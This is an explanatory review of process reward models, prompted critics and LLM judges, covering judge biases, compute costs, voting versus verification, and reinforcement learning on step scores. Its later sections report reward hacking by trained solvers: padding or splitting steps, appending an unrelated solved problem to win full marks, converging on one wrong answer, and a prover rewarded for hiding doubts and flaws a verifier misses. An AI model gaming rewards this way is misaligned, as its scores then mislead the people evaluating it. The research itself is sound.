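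Some attempts at step-level standards have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward, including verdicts from a prompted judge, without getting a useful training signal from any of them. Where a plausible reward existed, it was specific to the task, so one that suited linear algebra didn't suit logical inference. If that is typical, the standard must be easy to rewrite, because someone will have to rewrite it for every new kind of problem.

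### When the critic has habits of its own

A principle is only useful if the critic follows it, even when the critic would otherwise judge differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on language models as judges, reports that these models often rely on their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. This is especially easy to miss with familiar words such as "clear" or "coherent", because the critique will still sound sensible.

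*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this with a rule that leaves no room for interpretation. The judge sees how two responses did on five yes-or-no criteria. One response wins only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If response A meets only the first three criteria and response B only the other two, neither wins. In 577 cases, a judge named a winner that the rule didn't support and chose the same response again when the order was swapped. Every time, it picked the response that met more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out counting them. Random errors would have gone both ways, so the judge was probably counting out of habit despite the instructions.

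Many rubrics don't say what to do when criteria conflict, so the critic has to decide. The same study found that GPT-6.1-sol, a 2026 model, did this without stating its assumption in 29.8% of the cases with a real conflict. Better reasoning helps a critic apply a rule, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. A rubric that asks for "correct, clear and short" has this problem, because leaving out a line of algebra makes a solution shorter but less clear. "Correct and needed" avoids it by requiring a step to pass both tests.

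Yu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they varied the wording of their principles. They used pairs in which one response is correct but brief and the other is wrong but long and well formatted. When told to consider only accuracy, RewardAnything chose the correct response 82.5% of the time. When told to put accuracy first and use length only to break ties, it did so 81.6% of the time. It did notably worse when told that length and accuracy were equally important. The researchers compare this to the confusion of ordinary reward models, but it may not be a failure. A brief correct response and a long wrong one each meet one of that principle's two criteria, so the principle gave the model no reason to prefer the response that the test counted as right.

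They also found that the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could work less well than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred". The best principle listed the goals and included rules for resolving conflicts between them, such as that a short correct response is always better than a long wrong one. Adding a criterion without saying how much it matters can therefore make a critic worse.

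Changes that shouldn't matter can also shift verdicts. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites earlier studies in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the criteria, substantially altered judgements. The ThinkPRM paper reports that changing a few words moved F1 by 3 to 4 points. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one rubric item depends on which other items it is considering at the same time, even when the response is the same. So adding "is it needed?" to a prompt might alter the critic's answers to "is it correct?". Asking the two questions separately would avoid this but double the number of calls.

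### Who may change it?

Anyone who uses a PRM has to accept the standard in its training labels. This is inconvenient for a user with different needs, but it also prevents anyone from quietly changing the standard between two sets of scores. With a prompted critic, anyone who can edit the prompt can change the standard.

The principles may come from a user, a developer or another model. Yu and colleagues want users to write them, and argue that users must first work out which of their goals matters most. DeepSeek-GRM leaves the choice to the scorer, and Xie and colleagues leave most of it to GPT-5. Letting a model choose is most doubtful in self-critique, because a model that writes both the solution and the principle could choose a standard that its solution already meets.

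The solution can also influence how the critic applies the standard, since both are text in the same prompt. In a mild case described earlier, o3-mini credited an advertisement for its heading "Under 100 Characters". If a solution calls each of its steps essential, a critic checking for redundancy might miss more of the redundant ones, so a test set for the new standard should include solutions that make this claim.

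Scores from before and after an edit to the critic's prompt aren't comparable, even if the edit was only meant to clarify the wording. Comparing old solutions with new ones requires either keeping the exact prompt with the scores or running the critic on the old solutions again.

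## Which picks better answers for the same computing cost?

On a small or medium computing budget, sampling many solutions and taking a majority vote usually gives better answers than writing out checks of a few solutions. Written checks do better only on large budgets. A small trained scorer can weight the votes with almost no extra compute. Most of this evidence comes from scorers that judge whole solutions, so it is more informative about how much compute written checks use than about the value of scoring each step.

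### Counting operations

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, estimate running costs with a standard approximation, in which a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. Roughly the same holds for each token it reads, so

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A discriminative PRM with 7 billion parameters that reads a 600-token solution uses 2 × 7×10⁹ × 600 = 8.4 × 10¹² operations. A prompted critic with 32 billion parameters that reads the same solution and writes 3,000 tokens about it uses 2 × 32×10⁹ × 3,600 = 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 27 times as many. The critic's size accounts for a factor of 4.6 and the extra tokens for a factor of 6. If the critic reads the solution once and writes eight critiques, each counted as a vote, it processes 24,600 tokens and uses about 190 times as many operations as the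 PRM.

Because the critic writes out its critique, it uses more computation than even a very large PRM. A PRM with 72 billion parameters would use 8.6 × 10¹³ operations to score the solution, less than half of what the critic uses for a single check.

### What the count leaves out

The formula assigns the same amount of computation to reading a token as to writing one, but writing takes much longer. A model can read all 600 tokens of a solution at once, but it has to write a critique one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token.

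*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an algorithm's work, its total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. A 3,000-token critique needs about 3,000 sequential passes through the model, while the PRM needs one. Eight votes multiply the critic's work by almost seven but hardly change its depth, because the eight critiques can run in parallel.

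Batching means handling several requests together so that they share each fetch from memory. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports timings on a single H100 chip. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from January 2025, took 273 seconds to write one solution to a problem from the 2025 AIME competition and only 448 seconds to write eight together.

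They also timed two scorers on 32 solutions. Their own has 1.5 billion parameters and gives each solution a score with no explanation, which took 1.66 seconds in total. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write out its checks, took 3,424 seconds to check every solution twice. Going by the published operation counts, Heimdall's checks cost about 150 times as much as the small scorer's. In running time they cost about 2,000 times as much. (The small scorer also had less to read, because the team removed the solver's long preliminary reasoning and kept only the final write-up.)

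API prices can differ from operation counts even more. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists the cost of using several prompted models as graders. GPT-5.5, a proprietary model from 2026, cost $99.70 per 1,000 tasks and used about 17,000 tokens per task. The small open model gpt-oss-20B, from 2025, cost $0.08 per 1,000 tasks and used about 6,200 tokens per task. GPT-5.5 cost over 1,200 times as much but used less than three times as many tokens. The formula can't predict a gap like this because sellers set their own prices and don't always publish the size of their models.

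### When does training pay for itself?

A PRM has a training cost that a prompted critic doesn't, but it is cheaper to run. Let F be the cost of labels and training, and let c_PRM and c_critic be the costs of scoring one solution. After n solutions the PRM has cost F + n × c_PRM and the critic n × c_critic. The two are equal at

n* = F / (c_critic − c_PRM)

Below n* solutions, the critic is cheaper overall. If the critic costs no more per solution than the PRM, training never pays for itself.

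*ReProbe* (2025) gives a low figure for F. Its scorer is a small network that reads the internal states of the model writing the solution, so it is simpler than a full PRM and costs almost nothing to run. Step labels for 32,000 samples cost about $200, and training took about four hours on a GH200 chip. At an assumed $5 an hour for the chip, F is $220. If grading one task in the price list above counts as scoring one solution, GPT-5.5 costs $0.0997 per solution, and

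n* = 220 / 0.0997 ≈ 2,200 solutions

With gpt-oss-20B as the critic, at $0.00008 per solution, the break-even point is 2.75 million solutions. The choice of critic therefore matters more here than anything about the trained scorer. The formula compares only costs, so it is useful only if both scorers are accurate enough.

Full PRMs can take far more compute to train. Building the labels for HRM, a reward model from Liu and colleagues, took about 2,457 A100 chip-hours, and training it took another 120. Suppose a PRM that needs this much compute to train scores a solution in 0.05 seconds, like the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, and replaces a critic that takes 107 seconds, like Heimdall. Then n* is 2,577 × 3,600 / 107, or about 87,000 solutions, which is only 2,700 problems at 32 solutions each. The true figure is probably lower, because the training hours are for an older and slower chip than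 the scoring times.

Reducing annotation costs lowers F directly. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes using a PRM to help choose its own training data. From more than a million unlabelled samples, the researchers had a reasoning model label only those the PRM was least certain about. They report a ProcessBench score of 75.0 and estimate that they used 6% of the usual annotation cost.

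A generative PRM writes out its checks, so it must score more solutions than a PRM that only outputs scores before it saves as much computing as its training used. Zhang and colleagues used 960 A100 chip-hours to train the 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM. If it wrote as much as a prompted 32-billion-parameter critic, it would save only about 56% of the critic's operations per solution.

Each change of standard adds another F to the cost of a PRM because the old labels no longer fit. With k successive standards, training costs kF and the break-even point is k × n*. In the $220 example, someone who revised the standard every 1,000 solutions would spend $220 each time to avoid about $100 of GPT-5.5 calls. Both methods need some labelled examples to test a new standard, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

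### Solve again or check again?

The 32-billion-parameter critic could write six more 600-token solutions with the compute it uses for one 3,000-token critique. Earlier studies often ignored this alternative and compared voting with written checks on the same number of solutions, where the checks appeared better. For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write checks matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions, but it wrote 32 checks for each one.

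Singhi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the checks included in the budget. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, wrote both the solutions and the checks. If each solution gets V checks and a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions cost

C = S(1 + λV)

in units of one solution. The trained Llama's checks could be twice as long as its solutions, so λ is 2, and a solution with 32 checks costs 65 units. Two such solutions cost 130 units, slightly more than a majority vote over 128.

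Each check ended in a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. A solution's score was the average probability of "yes" across its checks, and the solution with the highest score won. The table's third column gives the computation that written checks needed to match voting, as a multiple of what voting used. The last two columns give the largest reported gain over voting and the multiple needed to reach it.

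| Model | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting (%) | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8 | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024), trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4 | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024), prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7 | 64× |
| QwQ-32B (2025), prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5 | 16× |

The last two rows show self-critique. Llama-3.3-70B also gained 2.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but that took 256 times the computation.

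The gains are small and the tests have few problems. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8 percentage points would be about five more correct answers. The evidence for voting at low compute budgets is stronger because the pattern is the same for every model and subject tested.

Voting picks better answers when little computing is used, because a few additional solutions make it much more likely that at least one is right, and a checker can't pick a right answer that isn't there. This advantage disappears as more solutions are added, and on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more votes won't correct it, but a good checker can still pick out a rare correct solution. This may be why the trained Llama's relative gain over voting was largest on the hardest MATH problems, at up to 30%.

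The quality of the checks matters too. When it was only prompted to check solutions, Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times as much computation as it did after training on checks written by GPT-4o. Most of the models also needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests single checks were unreliable. Singhi and colleagues expect better checkers to need fewer. They tested no models newer than early 2025, so a current critic that is reliable after one or two checks could overtake voting with much less computation.

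When the budget is large enough for both solutions and checks, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. For the trained Llama, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

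These results measure computation by the number of operations, not by time, and apply only where a program can check whether two answers are the same. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have almost no sentences in common, so a simple majority vote can't choose between proofs.

### Adding a cheap scorer to the vote

Montgomery and colleagues took up the question six months later and combined voting with their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. They had trained it to rank solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones, so it is an ORM, not a PRM. Their results show what a trained scorer that uses little compute can do, but not whether step labels would improve it.

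Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the cosine problem. Four give 28 and score 0.3 each, three give the correct answer, 152, and score 0.8 each, and one gives 14 and scores 0.95. A majority vote picks 28, and best-of-N picks 14. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer. The totals are 1.2 for 28, 2.4 for 152 and 0.95 for 14, so it picks 152.

The team also tried a pessimistic rule, which takes an answer's average score and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it:

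average score − α ln N / (n_a + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, n_a is the number that gave answer a, and α is 0.5. The score for 14, which only one solution gave, drops by 0.52 to 0.43, while the score for 152 drops by only 0.26 to 0.54. A single badly overrated solution is therefore less likely to be chosen.

The table shows the results with 32 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

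| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N with the small scorer | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic rule | 69.1 | 65.6 |

On AIME, the small scorer did worse than voting when used alone, but combining the two did better than voting alone. Scoring added 2% to the number of operations and about 0.1% to the running time.

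The researchers then gave Heimdall the same total budget for solving and checking. With two checks per solution, Heimdall was less accurate on AIME 2025 than the small scorer with voting until the budget reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations or, measured in time, 22.5 minutes per problem. Either budget is roughly enough to write 32 solutions without checking any. The gap was largest at 13.8 minutes, where the small scorer with voting was 15.3% more accurate. Heimdall did better on larger budgets, where new solutions added little. This agrees with Singhi and colleagues' findings on written checks, although Heimdall had training that a prompted critic lacks.

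Weighting doesn't always help. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a weighted choice among 64 solutions to each MATH problem was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a plain majority vote.

### When a vote is the wrong choice

A majority vote makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, while a vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always fail. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of 198 hard science problems. The researchers tried to detect such problems with little computation, using how far the solutions agreed or how confident the model was in its answers, but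 none of these signals worked well enough. They suspect that a useful signal would have to come from outside the model's own solutions, such as from a separate scorer, or from a point in the reasoning before the answer.

Other studies save computation by checking only when it might change the result. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker to explain its verdicts. The system writes two solutions and continues only if the checker rejects both. With solutions by Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, the system reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three quarters as many tokens as voting. Its accuracy advantage was largest when it could write only a few solutions. Voting on a small budget is therefore harder to justify when the alternative is a trained checker that can stop early.

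In *ReSolve* (2026), the model that wrote the solutions rereads some of them if they disagree or have no final answer. The model can then finish or correct work that a vote would discard. Sampling more solutions and rereading more of them fixed different failures, since a new attempt can supply an answer that no earlier solution reached.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied questions about videos and concluded that if a critic gains nothing from seeing the candidate answers, letting it answer the question itself takes less compute and is more accurate. Checking also didn't help, and sometimes made results worse, when voting already picked the right answer almost every time one was among the candidates. It was worthwhile only when voting left room for improvement and the checker was clearly stronger than the solver and came from a different model family.

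### Spending the budget before the solution is finished

All these methods need complete solutions. Guided search can drop a bad step before the solver uses more tokens continuing from it. In the same MATH experiments where the weighted choice lost to voting, guided search got 51.8% right with the same number of calls to the scorer. A version that adjusted where it used its calls got 55.2% right with about 45 calls instead of 64. These counts leave out the solver's work, so they don't show that the total computation was equal.

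Guided search can also make a PRM's mistakes worse. If the PRM overrates a false step, the search may drop every branch that avoids it. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, reduce this risk by leaving the choice partly to chance. The solver proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with probability

w = (V × Q)^α

where V is a PRM's score for the step, Q is a second model's estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from there, and α sets how far to trust them. With α = 1, if the false cosine identity has V = 0.08 and Q = 0.25, the system accepts it once in 50 times. A correct step with V = 0.95 and Q = 0.8 gets through 76% of the time. After five rejections, the system chooses among the rejected steps at random, favouring those with a high w. It builds several solutions in this way and takes a majority vote.

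Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method is more accurate on average than voting or ordinary guided search, and that the solver writes fewer tokens. But their main solver has 1.5 billion parameters, while V and Q each come from a 7-billion-parameter model. By the operation formula, scoring a token takes about nine times as much computation as writing it, so the number of tokens the solver writes is a poor measure of total computation. With a large solver, scoring would take less computation relative to writing.

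*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares self-critique with a small trained checker on coding agents, which take many actions to repair software. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 30,000 labelled actions and used it to check only selected steps by MiniMax-M2.7, a much larger 2026 model.

| Checking method | Tasks solved (%) | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 1.00 |
| The agent checks all its own steps | 75.3 ± 1.9 | 3.35 |
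| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B checks selected steps | 76.9 ± 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-4B checks selected steps | 77.2 ± 0.9 | 1.09 |

The methods' success rates are too close to rank them, but their costs differ widely. Self-critique more than tripled the cost with no visible gain in success rate, even though it cut the average number of steps per task from 46 to 39. The trained checker examined only 3.4% of steps and the untrained one 12.6%, so choosing when to check saved more than training the checker did.

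### Scoring by likelihood

An untrained model can also guide a search without writing anything. In chunk-level guided generation, from June 2026, a small model writes the solution and a larger one scores fragments of it by how likely it finds them. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, have the small model write k versions of the next chunk, each L tokens long. The system keeps the version with the highest score and continues from there. For a chunk c, a model π has the average log-probability

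ℓ_π(c) = (1/L) Σ_j log π(token j | everything before it)

Likelihood-guided selection (LGS) uses the large model's value alone as the score. Contrastive-guided selection (CGS) subtracts the small model's:

S(c) = ℓ_large(c) − ℓ_small(c)

On the cosine problem, suppose one chunk contains the false identity, with ℓ_large = −0.6 and ℓ_small = −0.4, and another contains the right identity, with ℓ_large = −0.7 and ℓ_small = −1.1. LGS narrowly picks the false identity. CGS picks the right one, by 0.4 to −0.2, because the large model assigns it a much higher likelihood than the small model does. Apart from the division by length, the CGS score has the same form as a step's reward in an implicit PRM, with the large model in place of the trained copy and the small model in place of the reference.

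The chunks have a fixed length because the large model tends to give longer reasoning steps higher probabilities. Chegini and Feizi found this when they scored whole steps, even after dividing by length. With natural steps of different lengths, the system would tend to choose long ones whether or not they were better. Chunks of 10 or 20 tokens worked well on most of the tests.

Very long chunks worked badly. When a chunk was long enough to hold a complete solution, the method became best-of-N, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 55.8% with 8 solutions to 52.6% with 32. Majority voting's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.0% over the same range. So the large model's likelihoods helped guide a solution in progress but were not useful for choosing among finished ones.

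The table compares CGS with search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the solutions, with 32 candidates at each point, and Qwen2.5-32B scored the chunks for CGS. Both are from 2024, and the PRM is from January 2025. The last column shows Qwen2.5-32B's results when it solved the problems itself in a single attempt.

| Test | PRM-guided search (%) | CGS (%) | Qwen2.5-32B alone (%) |
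|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| MATH | 69.8 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| Minerva Math | 32.4 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AMC23 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 52.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

CGS matched or beat the PRM in almost every comparison, with its clearest lead on the 272 problems of Minerva Math. Its leads were mostly larger when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model guided a 1-billion-parameter one. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-72B scored them, the PRM did better, averaging 65.2% against 63.7% for CGS. Chegini and Feizi suggest that the two Qwen models were too similar for the difference in their likelihoods to be very informative.

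The researchers matched the two methods by how often the scorer intervened in a solution, not by operations. This probably understates the advantage of CGS over the PRM, because the PRM has more than twice as many parameters as CGS's 32-billion-parameter scorer and PRM-guided search produced longer solutions. On Minerva Math with eight candidates, its solutions averaged 773 tokens, compared with 524 for CGS. Under the operation formula, PRM-guided search therefore uses about three times as many operations as CGS.

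CGS compares much less favorably with the large model alone. With 32 candidates, the small model writes 32 tokens for each one it keeps, and the large model reads them all. This takes about 33 times as many operations per token as having the large model write the solution, and the large model's own solutions were better on all five tests. Even in the 7-billion-parameter setting, the large model alone averaged 64.1%, slightly more than CGS. The large model may save some time by reading chunks instead of writing token by token, but in terms of operations, letting it solve the problem would be better.

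CGS needs no reward-model training, but it is less flexible than a prompted critic. The scorer's input is only the problem and the solution so far, with no principle to apply, and it writes no critique that a reader could check. It favours whatever the large model is likely to write, so a developer who wanted to penalise unnecessary steps would need a large model that seldom writes them.

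## What happens when a model is trained on these scores?

Training a solver on a scorer's output can improve the solver's reasoning, but it can also lead to reward hacking, even if the scorer chooses well among finished solutions. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the solver, so the scorer still gets the kind of solutions its developers tested it on. Reinforcement learning changes the solver in whatever direction raises the score, which can produce solutions unlike those used in testing.

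### Why a good ranker can be a bad reward

Suppose a PRM overrates one odd kind of solution, which the solver writes once in 10,000 attempts. In best-of-8, it would turn up on about one problem in 1,250. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, trained a solver on 17,000 problems with 16 solutions to each, or 272,000 solutions in one pass. In a training run of that size, the odd kind would appear about 27 times, and each time training would make it more likely.

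Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also pushes hardest towards rare successes. As in TIPS, each attempt's advantage comes from comparing its reward r with the average for its group (here, the 16 solutions to one problem), but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 8 of 16 solutions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful one has an advantage of 1. If only one earns the reward, the mean is 1/16, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and its advantage is about 3.9. The larger advantage helps when the rewarded solution is a correct answer to a hard problem, but harms training when the scorer rewarded it by mistake.

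As training changes the solver, the reward model also has to extrapolate further and further from its own training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model can learn from only a tiny fraction of them. They think the same problem helps explain why small changes in wording can shift reward scores a lot.

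Tests on a fixed set of solutions can't measure the effect of training a model on these scores. Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM to write only a label for each step and another to write an explanation before each label. The label-only PRM did slightly better on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7, but the other was the better training reward. The solver trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for the solver trained with the label-only PRM.

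Prompted critics are no safe alternative, because a model in training can exploit their scores too.

### Adding up step scores

Some reward hacking comes from the arithmetic that turns step scores into a reward. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards, which grows with every extra step that scores above zero. The effect can be seen by comparing three solutions: the flawed cosine solution, with its invented scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08; a correct three-step solution; and the flawed solution padded with three true but useless steps, such as adding 360 back to 208.

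| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| Flawed | 0.97, 0.95, 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| Flawed and padded | 0.97, 0.95, 0.08, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 4.91 | 0.08 |

When step scores are summed, the padded solution scores higher than the correct one, even though it still contains the false identity. Averaging rewards padding less, but the padding still raises the flawed solution's score from 0.67 to 0.82. An extra step can never raise the minimum step score.

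Using the minimum as the reward also has weaknesses. A solver could still gain by putting a doubtful deduction inside a longer step, where the scorer may miss it. The reward also depends on a single score, so one mistakenly low score can give a correct solution a low reward.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with rewards for right final answers. The researchers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step is right. Automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labelling didn't scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to counter it would take more computing and complicate training.

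The DeepSeek-R1 paper described PRMs as good at reranking solutions and useful in guided search, but reported that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. This claim was based on experience, without figures or a controlled comparison, but it was persuasive because R1 did so well without a PRM.

### Updating the PRM during training

PRIME, a method from February 2025, addresses drift by training the PRM alongside the solver. It uses an implicit PRM, which needs only final-answer labels. An answer-checker marks the solutions that the solver writes during its own training, and those marks update the PRM. This requires no extra solutions. If the solver starts using a style that the PRM overrates and that leads to wrong answers, the next updates should lower the PRM's score for that style.

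The updates can't correct every mistake, because the answer-checker still marks a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer through a false step. PRIME also needs an answer key throughout training.

Rahman and colleagues compare PRIME's published results with their own. PRIME averaged 43.6% on the six tests, while a solver they trained on final answers alone averaged 43.9%. The two solvers were trained differently, so this doesn't show that the PRM was useless. They think PRIME is still vulnerable to reward hacking.

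### Training a PRM without reference answers

SPARK, from December 2025, goes further by removing the answer key. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024) write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B, a stronger model from 2025, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. The researchers took the majority verdict on each step of a solution, then randomly picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step. They trained a generative PRM on about 63,000 of these checks.

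Training on voted checks instead of single ones raised the ProcessBench score of the PRM that explains its labels from 59.8 to 65.7. That PRM scored 63.2 when the checking model had the right answer in its prompt. The researchers conclude that voting can replace the answer key, though they report no version that combines the key with 16 votes.

They then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The solver averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when trained on final answers. On each AIME test the lead is only one problem, but the overall lead remains when the researchers average 16 attempts at every problem (about 45.2% against 41.4%). Some of the lead may come from the 32-billion-parameter checker, because the PRM had learned from its judgements, which an answer key doesn't contain. RL-TANGO, which trains a solver and a verifier together and does need correct answers, did about as well. On the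 five tests with results for both methods, it averaged 49.5% and SPARK averaged 48.9%.

SPARK's solver reached 47.4% with a reward based only on the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, although the PRM judged each step. SPARK also tests three ways of using the step labels directly. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME, where training on final answers reached 38%.

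| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Reward hacking observed |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1 | Appending a different, solved problem, until the researchers added format rules |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Lowest of the four | Splitting work into more steps |
| Final verdict plus step rewards divided by the number of steps | 41.2 | Merging everything into one step, if there was no step penalty |
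| Final verdict, applied only to steps whose label agrees with it | 44.0 | Splitting work into more steps, if there was no step penalty |

The last rule did best. It penalizes only the steps marked incorrect when a solution does worse than the others in its group, and rewards only the steps marked correct when the solution does better. In the cosine example, training would penalize the false identity and leave the two good steps alone.

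The appended problems caused the most damage. In one printed example, a question asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop for coffee. The solver works out the walking speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, and gives that as its answer. It then adds an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number and solves it correctly. The PRM gives the whole text full marks. Rewards rose to the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. An ORM trained on the same data showed no obvious problem until about step 400 and then failed suddenly, so stable early training does not rule out a later failure. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to any text with more than one answer or with anything after the answer.

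Splitting steps is a milder form of the padding problem. If one step in four is wrong, 75% of the steps are correct, but if the solver spreads the same work over 20 steps and still makes one mistake, 95% are correct. One problem took the solver 19 steps early in training and 39 later, when it was breaking simple additions into several calculations. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps led the solver to combine steps instead, because each of five correct steps gets 0.2 while a single large step gets the full 1. Both tricks are possible because the solver chooses where each step ends, a problem related to DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define.

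Rahman and colleagues also tried training the solver without the PRM, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. For about 150 training steps, this worked about as well as rewarding it for matching the answer key. Performance then collapsed because the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority votes were unstable as a live reward, although they were useful for making a fixed training set.

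So far, the researchers have tested the method only in mathematics, where they could check the results against known answers. They hope to use it where no such answers exist.

### A prover trained to judge itself

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned judges for mathematical proofs, a task where an answer key doesn't help. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. They report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs as correct.

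They began with a verifier. Experts gave proofs a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and predicts the score. With s for the expert's score and s′ for the verifier's, its reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier judges a whole proof, so it isn't strictly a PRM, though its rubric requires every logical step to be justified. Under the reward rule, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a low score earns full marks for that score even if it invented the fault it cites. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's critiques. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault lowers the reward.

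The prover came next. When the researchers merely prompted it to write a proof and assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they trained it on both tasks at once:

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × R_score × (meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment)

Here R_score compares the prover's own score with the verifier's. Output in the wrong format gets no reward. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof gets 0 if the prover calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the prover admits the flaws and describes them well.

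The rule doesn't reward every kind of honesty. Suppose the prover thinks a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. If the meta-verifier's rating is the same in each case, R_score averages 0.6 for claiming a 1, 0.5 for claiming a 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming a 0. The prover therefore does best by claiming a 1 and not mentioning its doubts. It is also learning to predict the verifier's score, so if the verifier misses a flaw, the prover gets the highest reward by leaving that flaw out.

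As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to label. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the objections. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or a 1 if no objection was confirmed. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say that checks showed good agreement with experts.

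On the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 critiques of each, and then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 critiques, and the model had usually identified the real faults in the others.

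This self-critique works on hard material, but only after extensive training. It provides little evidence about what a general model can do with a prompt, and it took far more computing than a single check.

### When the same judge trains and tests

A test becomes circular when the judge used to train a model, or a closely related one, also grades the model. Anything the model gains by exploiting the judge's mistakes then counts as progress. Suppose half of a prover's proofs are valid and another 5% contain a kind of gap that the verifier always misses, so the verifier passes 55%. If training raises the share with that gap to 25% and leaves the share of valid proofs unchanged, the verifier passes 75%, but an independent judge would find no improvement.

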